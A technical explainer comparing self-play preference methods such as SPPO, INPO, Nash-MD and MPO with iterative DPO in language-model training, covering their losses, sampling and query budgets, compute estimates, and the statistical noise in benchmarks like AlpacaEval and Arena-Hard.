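# Self-play preference training and iterative DPO at equal sampling, annotation and training budgets

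## How the two training loops work and how their results are scored

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. A model that has learned to predict text and imitate example answers can still give replies that users find unhelpful or unsafe. To correct some of this, developers compare two answers to the same prompt, record which is better, and adjust the model to make answers like the better one more likely. Early systems used a fixed set of comparisons. Much recent work instead repeats a loop in which the model generates new answers, a second model ranks them, and the first model is trained further on the rankings.

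Iterative DPO applies direct preference optimization (DPO) in rounds, each time training the model on the best and worst of its own newly generated answers. A self-play preference method updates the model according to how often its answers beat answers from itself or an earlier version. A typical example is SPPO, from *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, by Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024). That paper and others from the same year, many of them using models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, reported gains for self-play over iterative DPO. It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from the method and how much from extra sampling, ranking, training or tuning. That depends on details of the two loops and on how noisy the benchmarks are.

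### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for an answer and $\pi(y|x)$ for the probability that the language model, called the policy, gives that answer to that prompt. A preference pair consists of a prompt, a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$.

Human judgments are slow and expensive, so a trained model usually supplies them. A reward model reads one answer and gives it a single score, $r(x,y)$. A preference model reads two answers and gives the probability that the first is better, $P(y \succ y'|x)$. Getting from scores to comparisons takes an assumption, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry formula:

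$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that one beats the other. If answer A scores one point above B, and B one point above C, then A beats B and B beats C 73% of the time each, and A must beat C 88% of the time. Preferences therefore can't form a cycle in which C beats A more often than not.

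Wu and colleagues used PairRM, a small preference model with 0.4 billion parameters. It gives each pair of responses a relative score, and the scores for A against B and B against C need not add up to the score for A against C. Wu and colleagues consider this an advantage because people can also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Reward models came into use through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that procedure developers first fit $r$ to human comparisons, then train the policy to maximize

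$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the policy's answers, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference policy (normally the model before preference training), KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The procedure is computationally demanding because the usual implementation, as described in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), keeps four models in memory and generates new answers at every gradient step.

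DPO avoids most of this with some algebra. The policy that maximizes the expression above has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels when this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss on the policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the trainable weights:

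$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

The average is now over preference pairs. Each logarithm measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. The loss starts at $\log 2$, about 0.69, and falls as the winning answer's logarithm rises relative to the losing answer's.

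### One round of iterative DPO

Plain DPO uses its stock of pairs once. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, give the iterative version as an algorithm. One round goes like this:

1. Sample $K$ answers to each prompt from the current policy. Lin and colleagues used $K = 8$.
2. Score all $K$ answers with a reward model, or compare them with a preference model.
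3. Keep the highest-ranked answer as $y_w$ and the lowest-ranked as $y_l$, and discard the rest.
4. Train on these pairs with the DPO loss. The trained policy supplies the answers for the next round.

The loss is the same as before, but the new data come from the current model, so the comparisons concern mistakes it still makes.

The quality of the ranking matters a good deal. Lin and colleagues ran two versions of the loop on Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, changing only the source of the scores. After one ordinary DPO run, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 10.1%. Two further rounds raised it to 13.9% with scores from a separately trained reward model and to 11.1% with scores computed from the DPO-trained policy itself. This is only one small model, but the gap of nearly three points arose with the same training loss, so a comparison of losses that also changes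 the ranker is hard to interpret.

### One round of SPPO

SPPO starts from an update rule for repeated games. Let $\pi_t$ be the policy at the start of round $t$, and let $P(y \succ \pi_t|x)$ be the win rate of answer $y$, meaning its average chance of beating an answer drawn from $\pi_t$. The rule multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its win rate:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y|x)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \pi_t|x)\big)$$

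The constant $\eta$ sets the step size. Applying this rule to every possible answer is infeasible, so Wu and colleagues approximate it from samples.

1. Sample $K$ answers to each prompt from $\pi_t$. Wu and colleagues used $K = 5$.
2. Query the preference model on pairs of these answers, and estimate the win rate of answer $y_i$ as its average over the sample, $\hat P(y_i \succ \pi_t|x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k P(y_i \succ y_k|x)$. The average includes a tie of the answer with itself.
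3. Select the answers to train on. The algorithm allows all $K$, but in the experiments Wu and colleagues kept only the highest- and lowest-ranked, to match iterative DPO.
4. Fit the log-probability ratio of each selected answer to its win rate by squared loss, then start the next round from the new policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} - \eta\left(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t|x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)^2\right]$$

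Suppose one of five answers has a 90% chance of beating each of the other four. Its estimated win rate is $(0.5 + 4 \times 0.9)/5 = 0.82$, and the loss pulls its log-ratio towards $0.32\,\eta$. An answer with a win rate of one half has a target of zero, so its probability should not change.

The exact rule contains a normalizing constant for each prompt. Wu and colleagues replace its logarithm with $\eta/2$, which is where the one half in the loss comes from. Their appendix derives this value by assuming that every preference is a coin toss. If the answers had a strict order, the logarithm would be close to $\eta$ at the large step size they use. They chose $\eta/2$ because intransitive preferences had motivated the method, and they mention tuning the constant as an option.

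That step size is $\eta = 1000$, so the target log-ratio in the example is 320, which is often unreachable. If the starting policy gives an answer a log-probability of −200, the log-ratio can rise to at most 200, since no probability exceeds one. It therefore seems better to read the loss as setting the direction and relative size of each update than as fitting the log-ratio to its target. At the start of a round, the log-ratio is zero, and the gradient step raises or lowers each answer's log-probability in proportion to its win rate minus one half. Wu and colleagues also connect the loss to policy-gradient methods, the standard family of reinforcement-learning updates.

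### What the two loops share

With the prompts, $K$, the ranker and the selection rule held equal, the loops differ in one step.

| Step in a round | Iterative DPO | SPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | K answers per prompt from the current policy | The same |
| Rank | Reward model or preference model | Preference model |
| Select | Highest and lowest | The same, in the experiments of Wu and colleagues |
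| Train | Widen the gap between the two log-ratios | Move each log-ratio towards η(win rate − 1/2) |
| Repeat | From the new policy | The same |

Wu and colleagues built one of their baselines in this way: they implemented iterative DPO themselves and changed only the loss.

To see what that change does, let $a$ be the log-ratio of the winning answer and $b$ that of the losing answer, both multiplied by $\beta = 1/\eta$. When the preference model is certain about the winner and only the two answers count, the losses for one pair become

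$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(a-b), \qquad \ell_{\mathrm{SPPO}} = \left(a - \tfrac12\right)^2 + \left(b + \tfrac12\right)^2$$

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between $a$ and $b$. If training makes both answers less likely, the loser more so, with $a = -2$ and $b = -4$, the DPO loss is 0.13, lower than the 0.31 at $a = \tfrac12$, $b = -\tfrac12$. The SPPO loss is 18.5 in the first case and zero in the second. Wu and colleagues regard this difference as the main practical merit of their loss, because the DPO loss can fall without good answers becoming more likely.

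At the first gradient step of a round, when $a = b = 0$, both losses raise the winner and lower the loser by equal amounts. If the preference model is less certain, SPPO weights each pair by the margin of victory, while DPO weights all pairs equally. Any advantage of the SPPO loss must come from those weights or from later steps in the round, as the log-ratios move away from zero.

### The Nash policy

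Self-play methods also differ from iterative DPO in their stated aim. They look for a Nash policy: one that no other policy beats more than half the time under the given preference model. As a formula,

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x),\;y'\sim\pi'(\cdot|x)}\big[P(y \succ y'|x)\big]$$

For each candidate policy $\pi$, the inner minimum finds the opponent $\pi'$ that does best against it. The outer maximum picks the candidate that does best against its strongest opponent. Since a policy always draws with itself, the value of the game is one half.

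If three answers beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, a policy that always gives one of them loses every time to a policy that gives the answer that beats it. The Nash policy gives each answer a third of the time. When a single score explains all preferences, no policy can beat one that always gives the highest-scoring answer, so the distinction matters only when no single score can explain the preferences.

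SPPO's convergence guarantee applies to the average of the policies from all $T$ rounds and assumes that each round solves its fitting problem exactly. Under that assumption, the gap between the average policy and the Nash policy shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$. Wu and colleagues ran three rounds and reported results for the policy from each round.

### Budgets that can differ

Two papers can describe the same loops and still spend very different amounts on them. Six quantities matter:

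- prompts, and whether each round gets new ones;
- samples, which is prompts times $K$, summed over rounds;
- preference queries, meaning calls to the preference model on one pair of answers (comparing every pair takes a number that grows with $K^2$);
- gradient steps, which depend on how many answers survive selection, the batch size and the passes over the data;
- rounds, written $T$;
- tuning trials, meaning the hyperparameter settings and checkpoints an experimenter tries before reporting one result.

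Equal counts do not guarantee equal compute. A query to PairRM, which has 0.4 billion parameters, takes far less compute than generating a long answer with a 7-billion-parameter policy, though a larger ranker would narrow the gap. More of one budget also cannot always make up for less of another, because more samples per prompt give a wider choice of best and worst answers, while more rounds keep the data closer to the current policy.

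Tuning is the hardest budget for readers to reconstruct. For their initial DPO training, Lin and colleagues listed three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and three training lengths, which makes 27 combinations. Across the twelve settings they tabulated for Gemma-7B, accuracy at telling preferred from rejected answers ranged from 78.1% to 80.5%. Wu and colleagues selected settings for both SPPO and their DPO baseline by the highest average win rate on held-out prompts, with PairRM as judge, but they do not report the number of trials. That number matters because the best of twenty noisy results tends to look better than the best of two, even if every setting is equally good.

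### Three benchmarks

Most of the results come from three tests in which a strong language model acts as judge.

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each one, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of those probabilities. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that answer length easily distorts the win rate. The baseline model scored 22.9% against its own standard answers when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for detail.

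To correct for length, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model's identity, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions gives the length-controlled win rate. With this measure, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same two prompts. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction is incomplete, though. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was instructed to aim for.

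Arena-Hard uses 500 harder prompts, two from each of 250 topics. Li, Chiang and colleagues filtered them from 200,000 Chatbot Arena queries (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024). For each prompt, the judge compares the model's answer with one from a fixed baseline, such as GPT-4-0314, on a five-point scale. It does this once in each order, which makes 1,000 judgments per model. A Bradley-Terry fit converts these judgments into a win rate.

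MT-Bench is much smaller, with 80 multi-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, reasoning and coding (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, 2023). It scores a model's answers without comparing them to another model's. GPT-4 rates each turn from 1 to 10, and the result is the average, as *GATEAU* (2024) describes.

Li and colleagues measured how often scores on each benchmark clearly separated two models, using 20 leading models of early 2024. The two models' confidence intervals did not overlap for 87.4% of pairs on Arena-Hard, 83.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 and 22.6% on MT-Bench. Those models came from different developers and varied widely in strength. Two versions of one 7-billion-parameter model that differ only in their training loss are probably much closer in strength, so the percentages for such pairs would be lower.

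### How much of a difference is noise

A benchmark's prompts are a sample from all the prompts it might have contained. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them this way and derives the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the one an endless supply of prompts would give. For $n$ independent prompts, each won or lost, with average win rate $\bar s$, it is

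$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar s\,(1-\bar s)}{n}} \;\le\; \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The standard error is largest at a win rate of 50%, where it is 1.8 percentage points for AlpacaEval 2.0's 805 prompts and 2.2 points for Arena-Hard's 500. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the win rate, which is up to 3.5 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 4.4 on Arena-Hard. Fractional scores, which AlpacaEval's judge returns, tend to vary somewhat less, so Miller calls the formula conservative for them.

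For Arena-Hard, $n$ should be 500 rather than 1,000, because the two judgments of each answer are not independent. The formula is only a rough guide for the length-controlled win rate, which comes from a regression. MT-Bench needs a different calculation. If scores per question had a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error over 80 questions would be 0.22 on the ten-point scale, so a difference of 0.1 points could be due to chance.

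Comparing two models combines the uncertainty in both scores. For example, two models might each score near 28% on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a standard error of 1.6 points. If only the two averages are available, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{1.6^2 + 1.6^2}$, or about 2.2 points, so a gap must exceed roughly 4.4 points to be distinguishable from sampling noise.

A paired analysis can do better. Both models answer the same prompts, so an experimenter can subtract their scores prompt by prompt and study the differences. Prompts that are hard for both models then drop out of the comparison. Miller gives the standard error as

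$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\,\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts. At $\rho = 0.5$ the 2.2 points in the example shrink to 1.6, and at $\rho = 0.8$ to 1.0. Policies trained from the same starting model on the same prompts may well correlate strongly. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that pairing can expose differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison could. It requires the scores for each prompt, however, and a table of averages does not contain them.

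Some of the noise in the scores arises because a model that samples its answers gives different ones each time. According to *evalci* (2026), two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Sampling several answers per prompt and averaging their scores reduces this noise. In Miller's worked example, sampling two answers instead of one cuts the variance by a third, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the variance from the choice of prompts remains. Published error bars, where they exist, may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, which would make the true errors roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

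All of these calculations compare two particular checkpoints, but a claim about SPPO and iterative DPO concerns what each procedure produces on average. Rerunning a procedure with a new random seed changes the sampled training answers, the order of the data and the final weights. Lin and colleagues trained each of their scoring models with three seeds, and the standard deviation of accuracy on held-out data from the training source ranged from 0.1 to 3.7 points. These figures measure accuracy at ranking answers, so they do not carry over directly to win rates, but they show that seed effects can be as large as the sampling errors above.

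Reducing the uncertainty from variation between training runs requires more runs of both methods, not more prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that scores from repeated runs of each method have a standard deviation of 1 point. With one run per method, this variation contributes a standard error of 1.4 points to the difference between the methods. Combined with a paired standard error of 1.0 point, the total is 1.7.

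## What each method spends on samples, preference queries and training

SPPO is one of several self-play methods whose original papers report gains over iterative DPO or conventional reinforcement learning. Three others, INPO, Nash-MD and MPO, also look for a Nash policy but use different numbers of samples and preference queries. INPO and Nash-MD add a penalty to the game for moving away from the reference policy, so their Nash policy can differ from the one SPPO and MPO aim for.

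*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced INPO. In each round, the current policy generates responses to every prompt, a preference model labels a winner and a loser, and a squared loss pushes the gap between their log-ratios towards a fixed target. Each log-ratio compares the new policy with a blend of the original policy and the policy at the start of the round. Unlike SPPO, which needs win rates, INPO needs only the winner of each pair. Averaged over many pairs drawn at random from the current policy, these binary labels give the same update as exact win rates would.

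The pseudocode for INPO samples two answers per prompt and compares them with one preference query. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues instead followed an existing recipe for iterative DPO, sampling eight answers per prompt and using eleven queries to pick the best and worst for training. The reported scores therefore come from a version that used four times as many samples as the pseudocode.

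Nash-MD, from Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, has no separate sampling phase. At every training step it draws an answer $y$ from the current policy and an answer $y'$ from a mixture of the current and reference policies. It then queries the preference model once and updates the policy along

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\left(P(y \succ y'|x) - \tfrac12 - \tau \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)$$

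If $y$ is likely to beat $y'$, the step makes $y$ more probable. The constant $\tau$ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The one half is a baseline, which makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average and requires no computation.

MPO (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024, *Magnetic Preference Optimization*) is similar, but the opponent is an earlier copy of the policy, replaced at intervals. MPO also uses a different baseline, which requires one extra answer and one extra preference query, so each prompt takes three answers and two queries. The paper mentions the constant one half as an alternative baseline. With it, MPO would need two answers and one query per prompt, like Nash-MD.

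### The costs side by side

Wu and colleagues split about 60,000 prompts into three parts and used one part per round. With five answers per prompt, SPPO samples $3 \times 20{,}000 \times 5 = 300{,}000$ answers. Five answers form ten pairs, so comparing each pair once takes 600,000 queries. Their own iterative DPO baseline uses the same settings and the same number of answers and queries.

In the table, an asterisk marks totals that assume SPPO's 60,000 prompts so that the methods are on the same scale. $B$ is the number of prompts in one Nash-MD training step.

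| Method | Answers per prompt | Ranker calls per prompt | Answers trained on per prompt | Answers, full run | Ranker calls, full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO, reward model, K = 8 | 8 | 8 scores | 2 | 480,000* | 480,000* |
| Iterative DPO, preference model, K = 5 | 5 | 10 queries | 2 | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| SPPO, K = 5 | 5 | 10 queries | 2 | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| INPO, K = 8 | 8 | 11 queries | 2 at most | 480,000* | 660,000* |
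| Nash-MD | 2 | 1 query | 1 | 20,000 × B | 10,000 × B |
| MPO | 3 | 2 queries | 1 | 90,000 | 60,000 |

The MPO row covers its general-purpose experiment on an 8-billion-parameter model, with 30,000 prompts spread over four rounds. We assume one pass through the prompts.

A method that generates few answers per prompt can still generate many over a full run. Munos and colleagues trained every model for 10,000 steps. If each step used 32 prompts, for illustration, Nash-MD would generate 640,000 answers at two per prompt, more than twice SPPO's total. But those answers were summaries of online posts, and such summaries are usually much shorter than chat replies, so the number of answers is a poor guide to the compute used.

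The training column counts each answer once, even when a method trains on it repeatedly. MPO takes four gradient steps on each batch, so its 30,000 trained answers make 120,000 passes through the model in total. SPPO trains on 120,000 answers, two for each of 60,000 prompts, which also makes 120,000 passes if each round lasts one epoch (one pass through the data). In that case, MPO generates less than a third as many answers as SPPO for the same amount of training.

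### How queries grow with the number of answers

Comparing all pairs among $K$ answers takes $K(K-1)/2$ queries. Zhang and colleagues avoid this with a knockout tournament. For eight answers it goes like this:

1. Split the answers into four pairs and compare each pair, which takes 4 queries.
2. Let the four winners play each other until one is left, which takes 3.
3. Let the four losers play each other, with the loser of each match going on, until the worst is left, which takes 3.
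4. Compare the best with the worst, which takes 1, and drop the prompt if the supposed best answer does not win.

That makes 11 queries, against 28 for all pairs. When $K$ is a power of two, the general count is $3K/2 - 1$.

| K | All pairs | Tournament | Reward-model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 28 | 11 | 8 |
| 16 | 120 | 23 | 16 |
| 32 | 496 | 47 | 32 |

Zhang and colleagues present this linear growth as an advantage over SPPO, whose queries grow with the square of $K$. But at the settings in the two papers, INPO makes 11 queries per prompt and SPPO makes 10, because SPPO draws fewer answers. INPO makes fewer queries only if both methods use the same, fairly large $K$.

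The tournament also yields less information. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, while all three beat D. If A meets B in the first round, C wins the tournament. If A meets C, B wins, and if A meets D, A wins. The draw alone decides which answer the policy learns to prefer. Comparing all pairs would show that A, B and C are equally good. The tournament needs fewer queries, but it handles such cycles badly, and they are the main argument for using a preference model.

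SPPO could also use fewer queries than it takes to compare all pairs, because its loss requires win rates only for the two answers it trains on. With eight answers, the first three steps of the tournament find a best and a worst answer in 10 queries. Thirteen pairs include at least one of those two answers, and the tournament has usually covered six of them. Querying the other seven brings the total to 17, compared with 28 for all pairs. This changes how the two answers are selected, so it isn't quite the same algorithm, but the query count grows quadratically more because of the selection rule than because of the loss.

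Wu and colleagues tried a version of SPPO that computes the win rates from only the two selected answers. This saved no preference queries, because they still selected the two answers by their average score against all five.

The type of ranker matters even more. A reward model needs only $K$ scores, from which the Bradley-Terry formula gives every pairwise probability. Zhang and colleagues ran SPPO only with a preference model, on the grounds that SPPO requires pairwise scores, but the SPPO loss can also use the probabilities derived from a reward model. Those probabilities cannot represent cyclic preferences, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

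A preference model can allow cycles and still read each answer only once. Suppose the model turns each answer into a point on a plane, with coordinates $(u_1, u_2)$, and computes preferences from the coordinates:

$$P(y \succ y'|x) = \sigma\big(u_1 u_2' - u_2 u_1'\big)$$

Swapping the two answers flips the sign, so the two probabilities sum to one. Three answers spaced evenly around a circle of radius one form a cycle in which each beats the next with a probability of about 70%. For $K$ answers, most of the compute goes to reading each answer once, and each comparison after that takes a few multiplications. Comparing all pairs with such a ranker would therefore take about as much compute as scoring the answers with a reward model of the same size. The ranker's weakness is accuracy, because it reads each answer separately, while a model that reads both together can compare their details directly.

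### When self-play costs more

Self-play has a reputation for being resource-intensive, and Zhang and colleagues themselves make this criticism of earlier methods. The criticism is fair when a method estimates win rates from all pairs of the $K$ responses to a prompt and $K$ is large. At $K = 16$, this takes 120 preference queries per prompt, while iterative DPO with a reward model needs 16 scores.

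The criticism doesn't apply to Wu and colleagues' comparison of SPPO with their own iterative DPO, because the two methods differed only in the loss. If anything, iterative DPO used more preference queries than it needed. DPO requires only a winner and a loser, and a tournament without the final check can find both among five answers in six queries instead of ten.

MPO and Nash-MD sample fewer answers per prompt than a typical iterative DPO run, but they generate answers throughout training, so the policy, its opponent and the preference model all have to be available at once. SPPO, INPO and iterative DPO work in phases, so an experimenter can generate all the answers for a round, unload the policy, rank the answers, and then start training.

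The DPO and SPPO losses compare the new policy with one fixed policy, and the INPO loss compares it with two. The training answers don't change during a round, so the experimenter can compute their probabilities under the fixed policies before training and store the results. INPO's second fixed policy therefore adds some computation but no extra model in memory during training.

Nash-MD cannot use this shortcut. To sample from its mixture, it has to combine the probabilities from the current and reference policies for every token (a word or piece of a word). Running both models takes about twice the compute of generating an ordinary answer, so a pair with one ordinary answer and one mixture answer takes about as much compute as three ordinary answers of the same length. MPO uses less compute because one extra model serves as both the opponent and the reference policy.

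SPPO's convergence guarantee covers only the average policy, and the last policy on its own may keep circling the Nash policy. Wang and colleagues argue that a developer who wants the guarantee has to store every policy after training and use them together, which takes more storage and more compute at inference. The extra storage is necessary, but the extra compute is not, because a developer can answer as the average policy by picking one of the stored models at random for each prompt, which takes no more compute per answer than a single model. Wu and colleagues evaluated the policies one at a time, so their experiments needed neither the extra storage nor the extra compute, but the guarantee doesn't apply to the scores they reported.

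### What counts as an equal budget

To make their comparisons fair, the four groups held different things equal. Wu and colleagues trained each method on the same number of answers per prompt. Zhang and colleagues started all methods from the same fine-tuned model. Wang and colleagues gave iterative DPO the same starting model and datasets as MPO, and trained its reward model on the same data as their preference model. Munos and colleagues trained every method for 10,000 steps. They compared Nash-MD with conventional reinforcement learning, which needs one answer and one score per prompt, so Nash-MD drew twice as many answers per prompt.

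The compute behind these counts is easy to estimate roughly. A language model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, and six per parameter for each token it trains on. Suppose answers are 500 tokens long, and ignore the prompts. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, SPPO's costs per prompt are then approximately:

| Step | Trillion operations |
|---|---|
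| Generate 5 answers | 35 |
| Make 10 queries to PairRM (0.4 billion parameters) | 8 |
| Compute 2 answers' probabilities under the old policy | 14 |
| Train on 2 answers for one epoch | 42 |

Here ranking takes less compute than any other step, and doubling SPPO's queries would hardly change the total. With a preference model of 8 billion parameters, the same ten queries would take 160 trillion operations, more than everything else combined. Zhang and colleagues used a preference model of that size for INPO, whose 11 queries take about 176 trillion operations per prompt, 22 times as many as SPPO's ten with PairRM. These figures overstate the time that ranking takes, because a model can read a finished answer in one pass but has to write one token by token.

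With human judges at an illustrative 50 cents per comparison, SPPO's 600,000 queries would cost \$300,000, and the number of queries would be the only budget worth matching. Each query would also return less information, because a person gives a single vote rather than the probability a preference model gives. A win rate estimated from single votes against four other answers has a standard error of up to 25 percentage points. INPO suits human judges better in this respect because it needs only the winner of each comparison.

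A preference model processes two answers per query, so a query takes about twice as much compute as a score from a reward model of the same size. The preference model may also be more accurate. When Munos and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same summarization data, test accuracy peaked at around 78% for the preference model and around 76% for the reward model. For this reason, they consider it hard to set up a fair comparison between Nash-MD and conventional reinforcement learning, and say their experiments were not meant to show that one method is superior.

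The choice of which budget to match can determine which method has the advantage. Suppose SPPO draws five answers per prompt and makes all ten preference queries, while iterative DPO uses a reward model as large as SPPO's preference model. If iterative DPO also draws five answers, SPPO gets ten judgments per prompt and iterative DPO gets five, so SPPO's ranking is better informed.

With equal ranker calls, iterative DPO can score ten answers, twice as many as SPPO draws. If answer quality is normally distributed and the ranker makes no mistakes, the expected gap between the best and worst answers is 2.3 standard deviations with five answers and 3.1 with ten. If a wider gap makes better training pairs, iterative DPO has the advantage. Matching the number of tokens the ranker reads would let iterative DPO score 20 answers and widen the gap to 3.7, but it would have to sample four times as many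 answers as SPPO.

Which of these rules is best depends on who or what ranks the answers. With PairRM as the ranker, generation and training take most of the compute, so it is reasonable to match the number of answers generated and the number of training steps. It makes more sense to match total compute with an 8-billion-parameter ranker, and to match the number of comparisons with human judges.

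### How long SPPO trains

The largest uncertainty in SPPO's budget is the number of training epochs. Wu and colleagues list 18 as the "number of total training epochs", but they also write that each round carried forward the model from the first epoch.

They may have planned the learning-rate schedule for 18 epochs and stopped after one. In that case each round took about 310 gradient steps, at 64 prompts per step, and the whole run about 940. Or they may have trained for all 18 epochs and then gone back to the first checkpoint. That would produce the same model but take about 17,000 steps. By the rough figures above, the computation per prompt would rise from about 100 trillion operations to over 800 trillion. No plausible change in $K$ or in the number of PairRM queries makes that much difference.

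The schedule also affects the model itself. The learning rate rises linearly to a peak of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ over the first tenth of training, then falls linearly. A tenth of 18 epochs is 1.8 epochs, so the learning rate is still rising when the first epoch ends. By then it has reached $2.8 \times 10^{-7}$, a little over half the peak, and has averaged $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$. A run with a schedule planned for one epoch and the same peak would average $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$, 1.8 times as high, with the same data and number of steps.

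A third possibility is that the 18 epochs cover all three rounds, with six per round. The learning rate would then peak during the first epoch and average about $3.4 \times 10^{-7}$.

This matters less for Wu and colleagues' comparison of SPPO with iterative DPO, which used matching experimental settings for both. It matters more when the methods are run from different codebases. Zhang and colleagues ran SPPO from its official code and iterative DPO from another group's code. For INPO, they followed that other group's settings: 128 pairs per step, a peak learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, a warm-up over the first 3% of training and cosine decay. At 128 pairs per step, one pass through 60,000 pairs takes about 470 steps, half as many as at 64. Two methods can therefore train with the same number of pairs, the same number of epochs and the same peak learning rate, yet differ by a factor of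 two in the number of updates and by nearly as much in the average size of an update.

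## What theory predicts when budgets are equal

If SPPO and iterative DPO use the same number of sampled answers, preference queries and training steps, any advantage that self-play keeps must come from its objective, its loss or its convergence guarantees. The original papers argue mostly from the objective, because a Nash policy can handle cyclic preferences, which a single score cannot represent. The strength of that argument depends on how often preferences are cyclic and on what iterative DPO does when they are.

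### When one score explains every preference

Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, the win rate of an answer $y$ against a policy $\pi$ is

$$P(y \succ \pi|x) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)\big]$$

A higher score $r(x,y)$ raises every term in this average, so an answer's win rate rises with its score whatever the opponent does. No policy can beat the highest-scoring answer more than half the time, so always giving that answer is a Nash policy. If the top score is unique, this is the only Nash policy, because any policy that sometimes answers differently loses to it. A reward maximizer also always gives the highest-scoring answer, so both methods aim for the same policy in this case.

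A KL penalty can separate them. With a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the reward maximizer and the Nash policy become

$$\pi_{\mathrm{reward}}(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi_{\mathrm{Nash}}(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\,P(y \succ \pi_{\mathrm{Nash}}|x)/\tau}$$

The first weights answers by score and the second by win rate. Scores have no upper limit, but a win rate cannot exceed one. Take two answers that are equally likely under the reference policy, with $\beta = 1$ and $\tau = \tfrac14$:

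| Chance that the better answer wins | Its probability under the reward maximizer | Its probability under the Nash policy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 83% |
| 99% | 99% | 88% |

The two policies match when the answers are nearly equal and diverge as one becomes clearly better. They match only if $\beta = 4\tau$, because the logistic function has a slope of one quarter at zero. Using the same coefficient for both penalties therefore keeps the Nash policy much closer to the reference.

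Because win rates can't exceed 1, using them instead of raw scores could help when a reward model wrongly gives a bad answer an enormous score. This doesn't require a preference model, since the Bradley-Terry formula converts any set of scores into win rates.

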